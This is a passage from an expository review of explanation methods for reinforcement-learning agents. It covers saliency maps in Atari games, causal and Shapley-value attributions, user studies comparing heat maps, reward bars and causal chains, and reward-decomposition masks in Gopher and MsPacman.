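Atrey and colleagues tested three such explanations with a version of the Atari games that redrew the screen after they changed the game's state. They trained one agent for Breakout and one for Amidar, a maze game similar to Pac-Man, and made gradient, blur and object maps of both agents.

If a Breakout agent has learned to aim at tunnels, its saliency map should highlight the tunnel wherever it is. The researchers moved the whole pattern of bricks sideways, and the saliency on the tunnel weakened when the bricks moved left and strengthened when they moved right. The paddle had been on the right, so the researchers also moved the ball and paddle to the far left, but the original saliency pattern did not return.

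The saliency therefore depended on the tunnel's location, which rules out the claim that the agent recognises tunnels in general. The agent might still aim at tunnels in one part of the wall. The test doesn't show whether it does, because it measured only the saliency map and not where the agent sent the ball.

**The score.** In Amidar, the displayed score was often as bright as the player's own figure. One possible explanation was that the agent used the score as a guide to where it was in a memorised route. The researchers changed the number on the screen in four ways and recorded the first 1,000 steps of 50 games for each. They then correlated the change in reward with the change in the score's saliency on the object maps:

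| Change to the displayed score | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Reset to 0 every 5 to 20 steps | 0.274 |
| Replaced by a random number every 5 to 20 steps | 0.142 |
| Held at one value | 0.041 |
| Started at 3,000 and lowered at every step | 0.119 |

The agent earned less under all four changes, usually because it died early, but the saliency followed almost the same course as before. Only one of the correlations between saliency and reward is statistically significant according to the main text, but three are according to the p-values in the appendix. This matters little because even the largest correlation accounts for less than 8% of the variation. The correlations may also be partly artificial. When an agent died, the researchers set its saliency to zero and kept its reward at the last value, so an early death changed both measures.

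The experiment also partly supports the saliency map. Changing the displayed score harmed the agent's play, so the network used those pixels, as the map indicated. The map's brightness did not show how the agent used the score or how much reward depended on it.

**The enemies.** Enemies in Amidar seemed to become brighter as they approached the player, which suggested that the agent had learned to watch for nearby enemies and avoid them. The researchers compared each enemy's distance with its saliency over 1,000 recorded frames, then moved enemies closer or further away. A negative correlation means that closer enemies were brighter. The ranges cover the game's five enemies:

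| Type of map | In recorded play | After moving the enemies |
|---|---|---|
| Object | −0.298 to 0.119 | −0.063 to 0.039 |
| Blur | −0.320 to −0.191 | −0.126 to 0.132 |
| Gradient | −0.145 to −0.055 | 0 |

In the recorded play, all five enemies were brighter on the blur maps when they were closer, so Atrey and colleagues' conclusion that saliency and distance are essentially unrelated is too strong for that data. When the researchers moved the enemies, only one of the five kept a statistically significant relationship in that direction, and it was weak. This would be expected if something else that tends to happen when enemies are near makes them brighter. But the experiment had fewer observations for the other four enemies, so it could have missed a small effect.

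Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for exploring what an agent might be doing but cannot explain its behavior on their own. The three tests support this, though they cover only two games, with one agent per game.

### What researchers have found since

Huber and colleagues tested whether the maps reflect what a network has learned. They replaced the network's learned weights with random ones, starting at the output layer, and checked how much each map changed. The output layer influences the choice of action most directly, but randomising it changed Greydanus and colleagues' policy map relatively little. The map became much more sensitive to this change when the researchers scored only the chosen action instead of all actions.

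They also tested whether the brightest pixels in the map matter most to the agent. They started with a completely altered frame, restored the original pixels from brightest to dimmest in the map, and measured how quickly the network's output recovered. If the map is accurate, the output should recover sooner than with a randomly generated map. The table below shows the results for Pac-Man. Both columns measure the Q-value of the chosen action, and higher is better.

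| Map | Starting from a black frame | Starting from random noise |
|---|---|---|
| Covering patches in black | 3.08 | 0.54 |
| Blur | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| Random map | 0.53 | 0.85 |

The map made with black patches did far better than a random map when the test also used black, and worse when the test used noise. So a map shows how sensitive the network is to one kind of change, and another kind may give a different result. When the test used black, SARFA did best at finding what favoured the chosen action over the others, but it too did poorly with noise.

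Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) use saliency maps more convincingly in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They add up the saliency of each object over 50 frames, compare agents trained in different ways, and check the result against behaviour. In Breakout, the bricks received about 60% of the saliency for agents trained with two related algorithms, DQN and QR-DQN, and about 20% for agents trained with A2C and PPO. When the researchers changed the colour of the bricks, the DQN and QR-DQN agents lost nearly all their reward at some points in training, while the A2C and PPO agents played about as well as before. Changing the colour of the wall and the score display had no measurable effect on any of the agents.

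In a version of Pong with two balls, the ball with more saliency was also the one that agents hit when they could reach only one. This held even for agents that got no reward for hitting the second ball but still hit it sometimes. Beylier and colleagues repeated their main comparisons with three other kinds of saliency map and got similar results.

These results make saliency maps more useful for making predictions, but the Breakout test compared only four algorithms from two families. The families differ in other ways that could make an agent fragile, so the test does not show that 60% saliency always means greater dependence than 20%. The method also needs someone to label the objects in advance.

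No one can yet check a saliency map against a full account of how an agent's network reaches its decisions, because no such account exists. *A Differentiable Atari VCS* (Maier, Bayer and Krauss, 2026) points out that Greydanus and colleagues verified their maps only for hint pixels they inserted themselves. Maier and colleagues have rebuilt the Atari console in software so that gradients can pass through it, and their version reproduces all 64 supported games exactly. Researchers can therefore test explanation methods on a complex system whose workings they know completely, although that system is the console rather than an agent playing on it.

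*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of methods for examining neural networks, recommends saliency and similar methods for debugging and initial checks, but describes them as insufficient on their own for finding out how a network computes its answer.

### Is changing a pixel an intervention?

Wang and colleagues call saliency maps "associational", which suggests that the maps show only correlations. Their formula for the saliency score is the one for their own action score, with conditioning in place of the intervention. The saliency score is based on what the agent does given that one state feature is slightly higher and all the others have their recorded values.

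In the crop example, conditioning on a humidity of 0.60 would normally mean averaging the irrigation over all days with that humidity, whatever their sunlight and crop weight. A perturbation method instead intervenes on the policy's input. It takes one day, overwrites the humidity with 0.60, keeps the other inputs as they were and runs the policy, which gives 0.38 of water. Wang and colleagues' formula gives the same answer because it fixes every input to the policy, and a deterministic policy chooses the same action whether we observe those inputs or set them.

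The two scores differ because a perturbation method measures a direct effect and Wang and colleagues measure a total effect. They say the two scores agree if the feature does not affect other features, the policy is deterministic and there is no noise.

Atrey and colleagues treat a saliency map as an intervention on the pixels rather than the game. In their causal graph, the state of the game determines the pixels, which determine the network's output, which determines the action. Blurring a patch changes the pixels without changing the game's state, and can produce an image that would never appear in the game. The network was not trained on such images, so its output on them may be a poor guide to its normal behaviour.

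Changing the game does not always avoid this problem. In the Amidar experiment, one of the altered scores started at 3,000 and went down, which never happens in normal play. The agent may have lost some of the reward because the situation was strange.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, defend changing the inputs directly. They distinguish a real feature of the world from the number a program receives as input. Real features may affect one another, but the program's output depends only on its inputs, so setting an input is the right intervention for explaining the program. The other inputs should keep their usual joint distribution rather than be adjusted to fit the new value.

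One example is a program that returns its first input and does not use its second, where the two inputs are always equal, both 0 or both 1. When both are 1, conditional Shapley values give each input a credit of 0.25, because knowing the second also reveals the first. If we set the inputs independently, the second gets zero credit, which is correct because the program does not use it.

The same reasoning applies to the car that has to stop at an obstacle. Its policy uses only the distance left, so a saliency method is right to give the distance travelled a score of zero when the question is about the policy's input. If a faulty sensor changed only the reading for distance travelled, the car would brake at the same moment as before. Wang and colleagues consider the zero score a failure, but they measure a different effect, which is that the car would brake sooner if it had really travelled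 further.

*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) calls this disagreement the "indirect influence" debate and finds problems with both approaches. Setting inputs independently can produce combinations unlike any the model has processed, while conditional values require another model of how the features are related. Beechey and colleagues consider the problem with independent inputs too serious for agents, because a policy's response to an impossible state is hard to interpret. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) instead proposes the causal version described earlier.

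*Rational Shapley Values* (2021) argues that none of these choices is right in general, because they suit different purposes. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) recommends that every paper using Shapley values state which version it computes. It would also help readers of saliency maps if papers stated how they changed the image, because that choice matters just as much.

Images make the difference between the two questions especially clear. One pixel does not cause another, since the state of the game determines them all. A pixel therefore has no indirect effect through other pixels in the same frame, and anyone who wants the total effect of the ball's position has to move the ball. In Breakout, there are three ways to ask how much the ball matters:

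| What the researcher does | What can respond | What this measures |
|---|---|---|
| Blurs the ball in one frame | The network's output for that frame | How much the output depends on those pixels |
| Moves the ball in the game and redraws the frame | The picture, then the network's output | How the ball's position affects the agent's choice and its value estimate |
| Moves the ball and lets the game continue | Later frames, actions and rewards | How the ball's position affects the return |

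All three are interventions. We learn about the network's input from the first, and about the world that produces that input from the other two. A saliency map makes only the first, so if the red ball is bright on the map, the value estimate is sensitive to that part of the picture. To find out how much reward the agent would gain or lose if the ball were somewhere else, we need the third intervention, or a causal model good enough to predict its result.

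## Why causal explanations are harder to read than heat maps, and what tests with people show

A causal result, such as how much the reward depends on the ball's position, takes more effort to read than a heat map, which viewers can take in at a glance. However, viewers may come away from a heat map with a false idea of how the agent works. Researchers have tested both kinds of explanation with people but have rarely compared them directly.

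### One moment explained in three ways

Suppose the agent in the earlier braking car example works from camera images. The car's speed is 10, the gap to the car in front is 8 and the stopping distance is 6. A heat map of this moment would be the camera image with some areas shaded, probably including the car in front.

A table of causal scores would list the total effect of each feature on the reward:

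| Feature | Change in reward if it rises by 1 |
|---|---|
| Speed | −0.25 |
| Stopping distance | −2.1 |
| Gap to the car in front | +0.2 |

A causal graph of the same moment has seven arrows. Speed points to stopping distance, braking and reward. Stopping distance points to braking and reward, the gap points to braking, and braking points to reward.

| Form | What a reader can see at once | What a reader has to know to use it |
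|---|---|---|
| Heat map | The car in front matters | How the researcher changed the picture, and which output the brightness measures |
| Score table | More speed lowers the reward | The units, and which other variables could respond |
| Graph | Speed affects reward by several routes | What an arrow means, what a missing arrow means, and how to combine the numbers along a path |

The units in the table are easy to overlook. If the stopping distance is in metres and someone converts it to centimetres, its score shrinks from −2.1 to −0.021, although nothing about the car has changed. The reader also has to know that the scores are total effects. The direct effect of speed is +1, so a reader who confuses the two would think that driving faster increases the reward.

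The graph takes the most work to read. To get −0.25 from it, a reader needs a number for each arrow, and must multiply the numbers along each of the four paths from speed to reward and add the results.

A heat map requires no arithmetic, but it leaves out most of this information. The shading doesn't show whether a larger gap would raise or lower the reward. Speed may not appear at all, because no patch of a single still frame represents it, and a viewer can't tell that it is missing.

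### Names, numbers and size

A heat map uses a picture that the viewer already knows, so nobody has to define the ball or the paddle. Readers of a causal explanation have to learn what each named variable covers. Zhang and colleagues tested their causal graphs on eight people who had each played strategy games for more than seven years. Even these experienced players were first taught the rules of MicroRTS and the basics of causality, then given a quiz.

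By contrast, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, introduced heat maps to people with no training in AI as "like where the eyeballs of the AI fall". The phrase is easy to grasp but misleading, because the maps showed how much the agent's predictions changed when the researchers altered an object, for example by turning a friend into an enemy.

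Causal explanations quickly become large. Lunar Lander has eight state features and four main reward components, so a table showing how each feature affects each component over the next four steps would contain 8 × 4 × 4 = 128 numbers. Graphs grow even faster with the number of variables. The small version of MicroRTS that Zhang and colleagues used has 14 variables, which gives 14 × 13 = 182 possible arrows. They say that graphs with hundreds of variables remain hard to draw.

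Heat maps stay small partly because they usually cover only one question. Anderson and colleagues' agent chose among four targets and predicted six kinds of reward for each. The researchers could draw five heat maps for every prediction, or 120 for a single decision, which is too many for anyone to take in at a glance.

The numbers on the arrows are also hard to interpret. To understand the arrow marked −0.88 in Zhang and colleagues' graph, a reader has to remember that the number is the effect of raising one count by one standard deviation while the other counts stay fixed. Otherwise the reader can see that the effect is negative but not how large a change would cause it.

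### What researchers leave out

Researchers usually keep causal explanations readable by leaving parts out. Yu and colleagues kept six of StarCraft's hundreds of variables and two kinds of reward in Lunar Lander. Madumal and colleagues left out the middle of long causal chains.

Causal chains are hard to shorten because different readers need different steps. Madumal and colleagues say that they make no assumptions about what the reader knows, so an expert and a beginner get the same short chain. Only an expert can fill in a missing step, such as the barracks in the short Build-Marine explanation.

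Zhang and colleagues make a less visible cut: they use elapsed game time to fit their model but remove it from the graphs of single moments to prevent misinterpretation. The graphs are simpler, but a reader could not tell from them whether an agent builds something at fixed times regardless of what else is happening.

The eight experts rated the graphs on whether they contained enough information. The global graphs, whose arrows don't show the sign or strength of an effect, averaged 3.75 out of 5, and the graphs of single moments averaged 4.38. One expert accepted that an average effect could mislead, but thought users might still want to know its general direction. A shorter explanation can therefore be harder to use if it leaves out information the reader needs.

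### Tests of heat maps

People can find an explanation easy to look at, or feel that they understand the agent, without being able to predict what the agent will do, so these outcomes need separate tests. Ratings measure how people feel about an explanation, but only a task with right and wrong answers can reveal that they have misunderstood it.

Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, first tested whether people could connect heat maps with a game. The agent played Ms Pac-Man, and the heat maps were object maps, which shade whole objects. Forty participants, recruited at the University of Pittsburgh, watched a five-second clip twice, looked at three maps and judged whether the maps came from the clip.

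Viewers were right 61.0% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%. Their accuracy rose from 56.5% in the first half of the test to 65.5% in the second, so reading the maps took practice. But these maps were harder to read than most because they replaced the game picture instead of lying over it, so viewers could not see the walls of the maze or clearly identify the objects.

In a second task, half the participants saw three saliency maps and the other half saw three ordinary screenshots. Everyone then predicted which way Pac-Man would turn. The saliency group was right 58.0% of the time and the screenshot group 56.5%, which is not a significant difference. Each format contained information the other lacked, so we cannot tell from this result what a heat map adds to an ordinary screenshot.

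The maps may have helped in one of the ten situations, where Pac-Man could turn left towards a cherry or continue down towards some pellets. Among people who saw screenshots, 75% expected it to go for the cherry, while 60% of those who saw the maps correctly expected it to continue down. In another situation the screenshot group did better. Participants' accuracy clearly depended on the situation, but the evidence about any single situation is weak, because making ten comparisons raises the probability that at least one difference arises by chance.

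Greydanus and colleagues got a more encouraging result with an easier question. They showed 31 students two agents playing Breakout, one of which relied on the hint pixels that revealed an expert's move. The students judged which agent had the more robust strategy, first from plain videos and then from the same videos with saliency maps:

| Answer | Plain videos | Videos with saliency maps |
|---|---|---|
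| The normal agent | 35.5% | 58.1% |
| The agent that used the hints | 48.4% | 25.8% |
| Can't tell | 16.1% | 16.1% |

With so few students, the rise from 35.5% to 58.1% means only seven more correct answers, from 11 to 18. All the students saw the plain videos first, and no group watched them twice, so part of the change could come from a second look or from hearing the question again. But the maps probably caused most of the change, because two thirds of the students now named the hint pixels as the agent's main source of information, and those who changed their minds generally gave the "green dots" as the reason.

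The fault was also ideal for a heat map because it was tied to a specific place on the screen. Students could spot it just by noticing where the map was bright. Finding out what an agent does with the information in a bright area is much harder, even for specialists. Atrey and colleagues found that only 3 of 46 published saliency-based claims about agents had further experimental support.

Huber (2024), in *Towards a Combined Local and Global Explanation Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether people could use saliency maps to work out an agent's overall strategy. Participants watched short videos of Pac-Man agents trained with different rewards. For example, one agent got rewards only for eating power pills, and another got an extra penalty when a ghost caught it. Some videos showed moments a program had selected as important, and others showed moments the agent encountered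 often. Two of the four conditions added saliency maps.

The maps helped people identify some aspects of the strategies but usually did not improve their performance. Choosing important moments to show them helped more. Huber suggests that the movement in the videos made the maps hard to follow, and that laypeople struggle to infer how a highlighted object affects a decision. A heat map therefore loses part of its advantage as a single picture when people have to watch it change.

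### Heat maps and predicted rewards

Some researchers have compared heat maps with bar charts of the rewards an agent expects. Each chart splits a Q-value into its reward components, with one bar per component. Like causal explanations, these charts use named quantities, positive and negative numbers, and a scale that people have to learn. But they are not causal models, because they don't show what would happen if a state feature changed.

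Anderson and colleagues built a small strategy game for such a comparison and recruited 124 people, excluding computer science students and anyone who had taken an AI course. The agent made 14 decisions about which object to attack. At each one, participants predicted the agent's choice, then saw what it did, along with saliency maps, reward bars, both or neither, depending on their group. At the end they described how the agent made decisions, and the researchers scored their descriptions.

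People who saw both explanations described the agent significantly better than those who saw neither (p = 0.005). The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the explanations had no effect, and researchers usually count values below 0.05 as significant. Neither explanation alone produced a significant improvement.

Anderson and colleagues also pooled the groups to separate the effects of reward bars and saliency maps. Everyone who saw reward bars, with or without maps, did significantly better than everyone who didn't (p = 0.012). The same comparison for saliency maps was not significant (p = 0.086). This does not prove that bars are better than maps, because they report no direct test of the bars group against the maps group.

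Of the 46 participants who wrote in their descriptions that the agent tried to maximise its score, 36 had seen the reward bars. The bars revealed a mistake in the agent's predictions. During training it had sometimes attacked friendly units at random, so it still predicted penalties for such attacks even though it had stopped making them. Only eight people noticed this, and all eight had seen the bars.

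Fifteen participants mentioned that the agent changed its behaviour when it was about to die, and 10 of them had seen saliency maps. About half of all participants had seen the maps, so chance could easily produce a split of 10 to 5.

However, no type of explanation consistently improved participants' predictions of the agent's actions, and no group improved during the session. At one decision, everyone who saw only reward bars predicted wrongly. The agent's own health affected that decision, which saliency maps would have shown them. At another, 77% of all participants expected the agent to attack a tank that threatened a friend, but it attacked an enemy fort worth more points.

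At three of the 14 decisions, the people with both explanations did worst and the people with neither did best. In one of these, the agent attacked the enemy with the lowest health. People without explanations could guess this from a simple rule, while some of those with both tried to consider everything they had seen. One complained that the maps and bars made it confusing to find the main factor.

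The people who saw both explanations described the agent best, but they also had the most trouble using them under time pressure. At every decision, they were delayed by more than the separate delays for maps and bars added together. They exceeded the time limit 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined.

Huber got a stronger result for reward bars. In an experiment, 159 people judged which sources of points, such as normal pills or power pills, each Pac-Man agent preferred. People who saw reward bars did significantly better than those who saw only videos (p < 0.001), whether the bars came with important moments or common ones.

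The task favoured the bars, as Huber acknowledges. Huber worked out the agents' true preferences from their Q-values and actions, so the bars showed some of the numbers that determined the right answers. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) also notes that people with bars saw still pictures, so they lacked the context that the videos gave. They did better anyway, but the experiment cannot separate the effect of the bars from any benefit of having a still picture to study.

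Even the bars were hard to use when they were nearly the same height. One agent slightly preferred blue ghosts to normal pills, but only 20% of people who saw bars at common moments and 31% of those who saw bars at important moments recognised this. The bars did not make people significantly more satisfied. Average satisfaction was between 5.34 and 5.39 out of 7 in the three groups that got bars, important moments or both, compared with 4.93 in the group that got neither. Confidence hardly differed between groups, even though people who saw bars were right more often.

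In another experiment, Huber showed people edited game pictures in which the agent would have chosen a different action. Participants picked the objects that mattered most to each agent, then decided which of two agents they would trust to score more points or survive longer. Huber reports that such pictures can help people understand an agent's strategy. According to *GANterfactual-RL* (2023), which describes the same experiment, people who saw the edited pictures spent about as long on the main tasks as people who did not. Explanations of what would have happened otherwise therefore need not slow people down, at least when they are pictures.

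### Tests of causal chains

Madumal and colleagues ran the best-known test of causal explanations for reinforcement learning agents. They recruited 120 paid online workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk and divided them evenly into four groups. Participants watched five clips of an agent playing StarCraft II. Those who got explanations could ask why the agent had or had not taken an action, and received a written answer beside a small graph.

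One group saw the short causal chains described earlier, and a second saw a more detailed version that included the agent's individual moves. A third was told which relevant variable each action was likely to increase, and the fourth got no explanation. Everyone then watched eight new clips and predicted the agent's next action after each. A correct answer earned 2 points, "I don't know" earned 1 and a wrong answer earned none, so the maximum was 16.

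| Explanation | Mean score | p-value against no explanation | p-value against relevant variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short causal chain | 10.90 | 0.006 | 0.034 |
| Detailed causal chain | 10.20 | 0.097 | 0.316 |
| Relevant variables | 8.97 | 0.930 | |
| None | 8.53 | | |

These p-values come from the paper's table because its main text swaps the first two. The short chains helped, but only modestly. If "I don't know" counts as wrong, people with short chains averaged about five and a half correct predictions out of eight, compared with a little over four for people without explanations.

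The detailed chains did not do significantly better than either alternative. Their average was slightly lower than that of the short chains, though not significantly (p = 0.735). The extra detail therefore brought no measurable benefit, which gives some support to shortening the chains.

Participants' ratings showed a different pattern from their predictions. They rated the short chains as significantly more complete, sufficient and satisfying than the relevant variables. But their ratings of how well they understood the agent were not significantly higher with the chains than with relevant variables (p = 0.316) or with no explanation (p = 0.497). Trust did not rise significantly either. Madumal and colleagues suggest that people may need more interaction before they trust an agent, or that this one was not a trustworthy player.

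It is also unclear what participants learned, because the chains describe the game, not the agent's policy. Participants rated their experience of the game at 2.02 out of 5 on average, so many may have predicted better because they now understood the game. Madumal and colleagues found no correlation between experience and scores, which is some evidence against this, though they used a simplified version of the game. A group taught the rules but told nothing about the agent would have helped show whether people had learned about the game or the agent. The experiment also had no group that saw saliency maps.

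### What people say, and what helps them predict

Before designing a new kind of explanation, *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* examined how people explain agents in their own words. Thirty participants watched StarCraft agents, predicted their actions and wrote 240 explanations. They most often mentioned the agent's actions and features of the game, followed by the agent's future actions. One participant wrote that the agent would want barracks so that it could train soldiers. Even people who had received no explanations used causal language, which supports the idea that people find causes a natural way to explain behaviour but does not show that they find a causal graph easy to read.

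The paper then tested its distal explanations, which add the next important action that the current one makes possible. Ninety people each worked through three tasks, one without explanations, one with the older causal chains and one with distal explanations. They made four predictions in each task:

| Task | No explanation | Causal chain | Distal explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fight an enemy | 38% | 50% or 53% | 60% |
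| Rescue a missing unit | 62% | 71% | 80% |
| Build something with the agent | 46% | 50% | 81% |

The paper gives two figures for the older causal chains in the fighting task. Whichever is right, the chains did less well than the first experiment suggested. They were significantly better than no explanation only in the fighting task, and only in a test that compared the proportions of correct answers (p = 0.019). That kind of test assumes the answers are independent, but each person gave four. A t-test of the same difference gave p = 0.056.

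Distal explanations significantly beat no explanation in all three tasks, but beat the older chains only in the building task, with an improvement from 50% to 81%. In that task, unlike the others, participants had to choose what they themselves should do next to help the agent, instead of predicting what the agent would do. An explanation that mentions the next action may have come close to giving them the answer.

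In the building task, participants rated their understanding higher when they also gave more correct answers. The share of top ratings was 42% for distal explanations and 19% for causal chains. In the other two tasks, the ratings did not differ significantly. Madumal and colleagues had found that predictions improved without a significant rise in these ratings, so ratings cannot reliably replace a test of prediction.

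### A causal graph against feature scores

Zhang and colleagues came closest to comparing a causal explanation with the kind of information in a saliency map. Their eight experts predicted what would happen next in games of MicroRTS. For some questions, they had a causal graph of the current moment. For others, they could look back at earlier moments and see SHAP values, which estimate each feature's Shapley value. The main text mentions the SHAP values, but the appendix lists only the current and earlier moments.

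The experts answered all eight questions correctly with the graphs and four of eight without them. Every expert worked under both conditions on different questions, which helps to balance differences in skill. If each expert answered one question per condition, as the totals suggest, four did better with the graph, none did worse and four did equally well. But chance alone would make all four differences favor the same condition one time in eight. Zhang and colleagues call the results exploratory.

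The questions also suited the graphs. One asked which type of friendly unit would be affected first if the enemy built more heavy soldiers. A person with the graph could look for an arrow from enemy heavy soldiers to a friendly unit, while a person with SHAP values would have to infer the connection. Such questions fairly test whether people can read the graph, but they are weaker evidence of which explanation gives a better general understanding of the agent.

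The experts liked the graphs, rating those of single moments 4.63 out of 5 for helping them understand the agent. One said the direction of the arrows gave more confidence in predicting the agent's next moves than SHAP did. However, the experts gave no matching ratings for SHAP, and the researchers were asking about their own system.

One expert, who had played strategy games for years, also could not at first make sense of the loop formed by the two negative arrows between heavy and ranged soldiers, even after taking a lesson on causality and passing a quiz. The expert recognised the trade-off between the two types only after the experimenter explained the loop.

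None of these experiments gave one group a causal explanation and another group a saliency map of the same agent. The claim that causal explanations are harder to read therefore rests on indirect evidence, such as this expert's confusion, the lessons participants needed and the cuts researchers make. Anderson and colleagues' timings show that people can have too much to read, but those timings are for reward bars and saliency maps, not causal graphs.

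Causal chains raised prediction scores in StarCraft, and saliency maps did not raise them in Ms Pac-Man, but these results can't be compared directly because the games, questions and comparison groups were all different. A direct test would show both explanations of the same decisions to similar people, measure how long they took, and ask them to predict what the agent would do in new situations. It would also need questions whose answers people could not read off either explanation.

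## Causal methods that present their results as pictures

Some researchers try to combine the strengths of causal explanations and saliency maps by working out causes first and then drawing them. In *Causal State Distillation for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Zhao and colleagues shade the parts of a game frame that matter for each part of the reward. Kekić and colleagues draw heat maps that cover whole episodes, and others generate an altered frame in which the agent would have acted differently. Such a picture keeps its causal meaning only if changing what it highlights would change the action or the reward.

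### A mask for each part of the reward

In the Atari game Gopher, the agent controls a farmer who protects carrots from a gopher that tunnels up to eat them. The agent earns a reward of 0.8 for hitting the gopher and 0.15 for filling in a hole. Lu and colleagues want to show which part of the screen is associated with each reward.

The causal model assumes that hidden factors influence each frame. Some factors, such as the positions of the farmer and the gopher in the game Gopher, also influence the action and the reward. Others, such as the displayed score, influence only the frame. The action also influences the reward. Each reward component depends on its own subset of the factors, and these subsets can overlap. In Gopher, for example, the farmer's position affects both rewards.

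Nobody labels the factors in advance, so neural networks have to find them. One network turns the frame into a grid of learned features. For each reward component, another network produces a mask that gives every cell a weight. The program multiplies the features by these weights, so a weight of 0 blocks a cell. Each mask looks like a saliency map when drawn over the frame.

Training pushes the networks to meet four requirements:

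1. **Ignore irrelevant factors.** The researchers blend each frame with one that lacks the displayed score, and train the features to stay the same.
2. **Predict the reward.** A further network predicts one reward component from each masked frame and the action. The predictions have to add up to the actual reward.
3. **Stay small.** The training penalises the total weight of each mask.
4. **Avoid overlap.** The training also penalises information that the masked frames share.

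Only the first requirement involves an intervention, which changes the picture rather than the game. The second is about prediction, so a mask could meet it by covering something that merely tends to appear when the agent earns a reward. The third and fourth make the masks easier to read, but a small, separate mask can still cover the wrong thing.

### Learning from rewards or from Q-values

Lu and colleagues train the masks in two ways. In the first, called R-Mask, the masks learn to predict the reward as described above, and training requires only the total reward. The agent still chooses its actions from the whole frame, so an R-Mask picture shows what helps to predict the next reward, which may differ from what the agent acted on.

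In the second, called Q-Mask, the agent computes a separate Q-value for each reward component from the masked frame. The agent uses these masks to choose its actions, which makes them more faithful, but the game has to provide each reward component separately. The masks also restrict what the agent can learn from. After 10 million steps, the Q-Mask agent scored 8,079 points in Gopher and 5,818 in MsPacman, compared with 8,671 and 6,962 for the R-Mask agent.

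Lu and colleagues argued for learning from rewards partly by comparing two saliency maps. They trained an agent without masks to predict each reward component as well as its Q-value, then made gradient-based maps of both predictions. In the frame they show, the agent had just earned 0.15 for filling a hole. The map for the Q-value of filling holes highlighted the scoreboard, while the map for the predicted reward highlighted the farmer and some of the ground, which was more relevant but not precise.

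Lu and colleagues call the first result a causal fallacy because the reward raises the score. As with the displayed scores discussed earlier, the map may still correctly show what the network relies on, but the bright digits do not produce the reward. Lu and colleagues suggest that Q-values make this mistake more likely because they compress a long future into one number, while a predicted reward concerns only the next step. They illustrate the difference with an example and do not measure how often it occurs.

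The masks do not solve this problem on their own. The first training requirement is meant to make the network ignore the score, so the researchers had to know beforehand that the score was irrelevant. Lu and colleagues suspect that Q-Mask may still link rewards to changes in the score. The requirements did help with another distraction, a passing bird. When a network had to predict unknown reward components from the whole frame, its saliency maps highlighted the bird, while the R-Mask pictures concentrated on the farmer and the gopher.

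### How much the masks preserve

Lu and colleagues tested the R-Mask pictures by giving the masked frames to the agent's Q-value networks and measuring fidelity, the share of frames for which the networks still chose the same action. They also trained a version that did not require masks to stay small or avoid overlap.

| Game | Masks | Fidelity | Share of the frame let through | Best score in reward units |
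|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | All requirements | 84.58% | 0.106 | 14.54 |
| Gopher | Without size and overlap requirements | 79.92% | 0.488 | 12.48 |
| MsPacman | All requirements | 65.75% | 0.435 | 27.86 |
| MsPacman | Without size and overlap requirements | 88.16% | 0.932 | 29.65 |

In Gopher, the small masks were easier to read, letting through about a tenth of the frame, and they also preserved more of the agent's choices than the larger masks did. In MsPacman, the more readable masks preserved far fewer of the agent's choices. The 88.16% score came from masks that blocked almost nothing, and a mask that blocked nothing would score 100%. With the full set of requirements, masking changed the agent's action about a third of the time. Some of these changes may have happened because the Q-value networks were trained on unmasked frames and the masked ones were unlike their training data.

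It is unclear whether the overlap requirement worked. Higher overlap scores are better according to the heading of the results table, but worse according to the main text. If lower is better, the extra requirements improved the score in MsPacman, from 32.74 to −8.449, but worsened it in Gopher, from 2.8 to 9.43. The negative score in MsPacman is also inconsistent with the formula in the appendix, which estimates overlap from the sizes of the masks and could not give a negative number.

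A dark area in a mask is also easy to misread. In MsPacman, the Q-Mask masks let through only 0.00034 of the frame by the same measure, so a picture of them would be almost black, yet the agent still scored 19.75. Later layers of a network can amplify small values, so a faint cell may carry as much information as a bright one.

Bright areas look more precise than they are. With the layer sizes that Lu and colleagues list, each cell of the feature grid draws on a 36 × 36 pixel patch of an 84 × 84 frame, so a small bright spot can depend on nearly a fifth of the screen.

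### From a mask to a reason

In the main Gopher example, the agent moves left instead of moving left and striking at the same time. Its Q-values show why it prefers this:

| Action | Gopher reward | Ground reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.882 | 0.683 | 1.565 |
| Left and strike | 0.486 | 0.730 | 1.216 |

The preference for moving left comes from the gopher reward, where left is ahead by 0.396. One mask covers the farmer and the gopher, and the other covers the ground. In the next state, the agent receives both rewards, 0.95 in total, and the networks predict 0.827 for the gopher and 0.199 for the ground. A reader learns more from the table and the masks than from an ordinary saliency map, because they connect a place on the screen with a named reward.

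Lu and colleagues go further and conclude that the agent moves left to earn both rewards at once. The masks are consistent with this explanation but don't test it. One could test this by removing the gopher from the game and checking whether the agent still moves left. The researchers acknowledge that some of their interpretations are subjective and leave a user study to future work.

In one of their MsPacman examples, the agent moves down near a ghost, and the relevant mask is bright around both of them. The caption says first that this move evades the ghost, and then that Pacman deliberately runs into the ghost and earns a reward. The mask fits both explanations because it does not show whether the ghost raises or lowers the expected reward.

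In MsPacman, too, the screen does not divide neatly between rewards. The agent earns 0.25 for a dot, 1 for an energy pill and 5 for a ghost, but it can eat ghosts only after eating a pill. The masks for ghosts and pills often looked alike, which is reasonable because the two rewards share causes, but the training penalises similar masks. The dots are spread across the maze and earn little, so the networks predicted their reward poorly and rarely produced a compact mask for them.

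Lu and colleagues name as a limit that the method has nothing to divide in games with a single kind of reward. Games with many kinds of reward would need many masks and therefore more computation.

### A test with a known answer

Lu and colleagues also tried a small problem where they knew the correct masks. An agent moves on a 4 × 4 grid that contains a treasure worth 2 and a monster worth −2. The state is a list of six coordinates, two each for the agent, the treasure and the monster. The mask for the treasure reward should let through the agent's and the treasure's coordinates and block the monster's.

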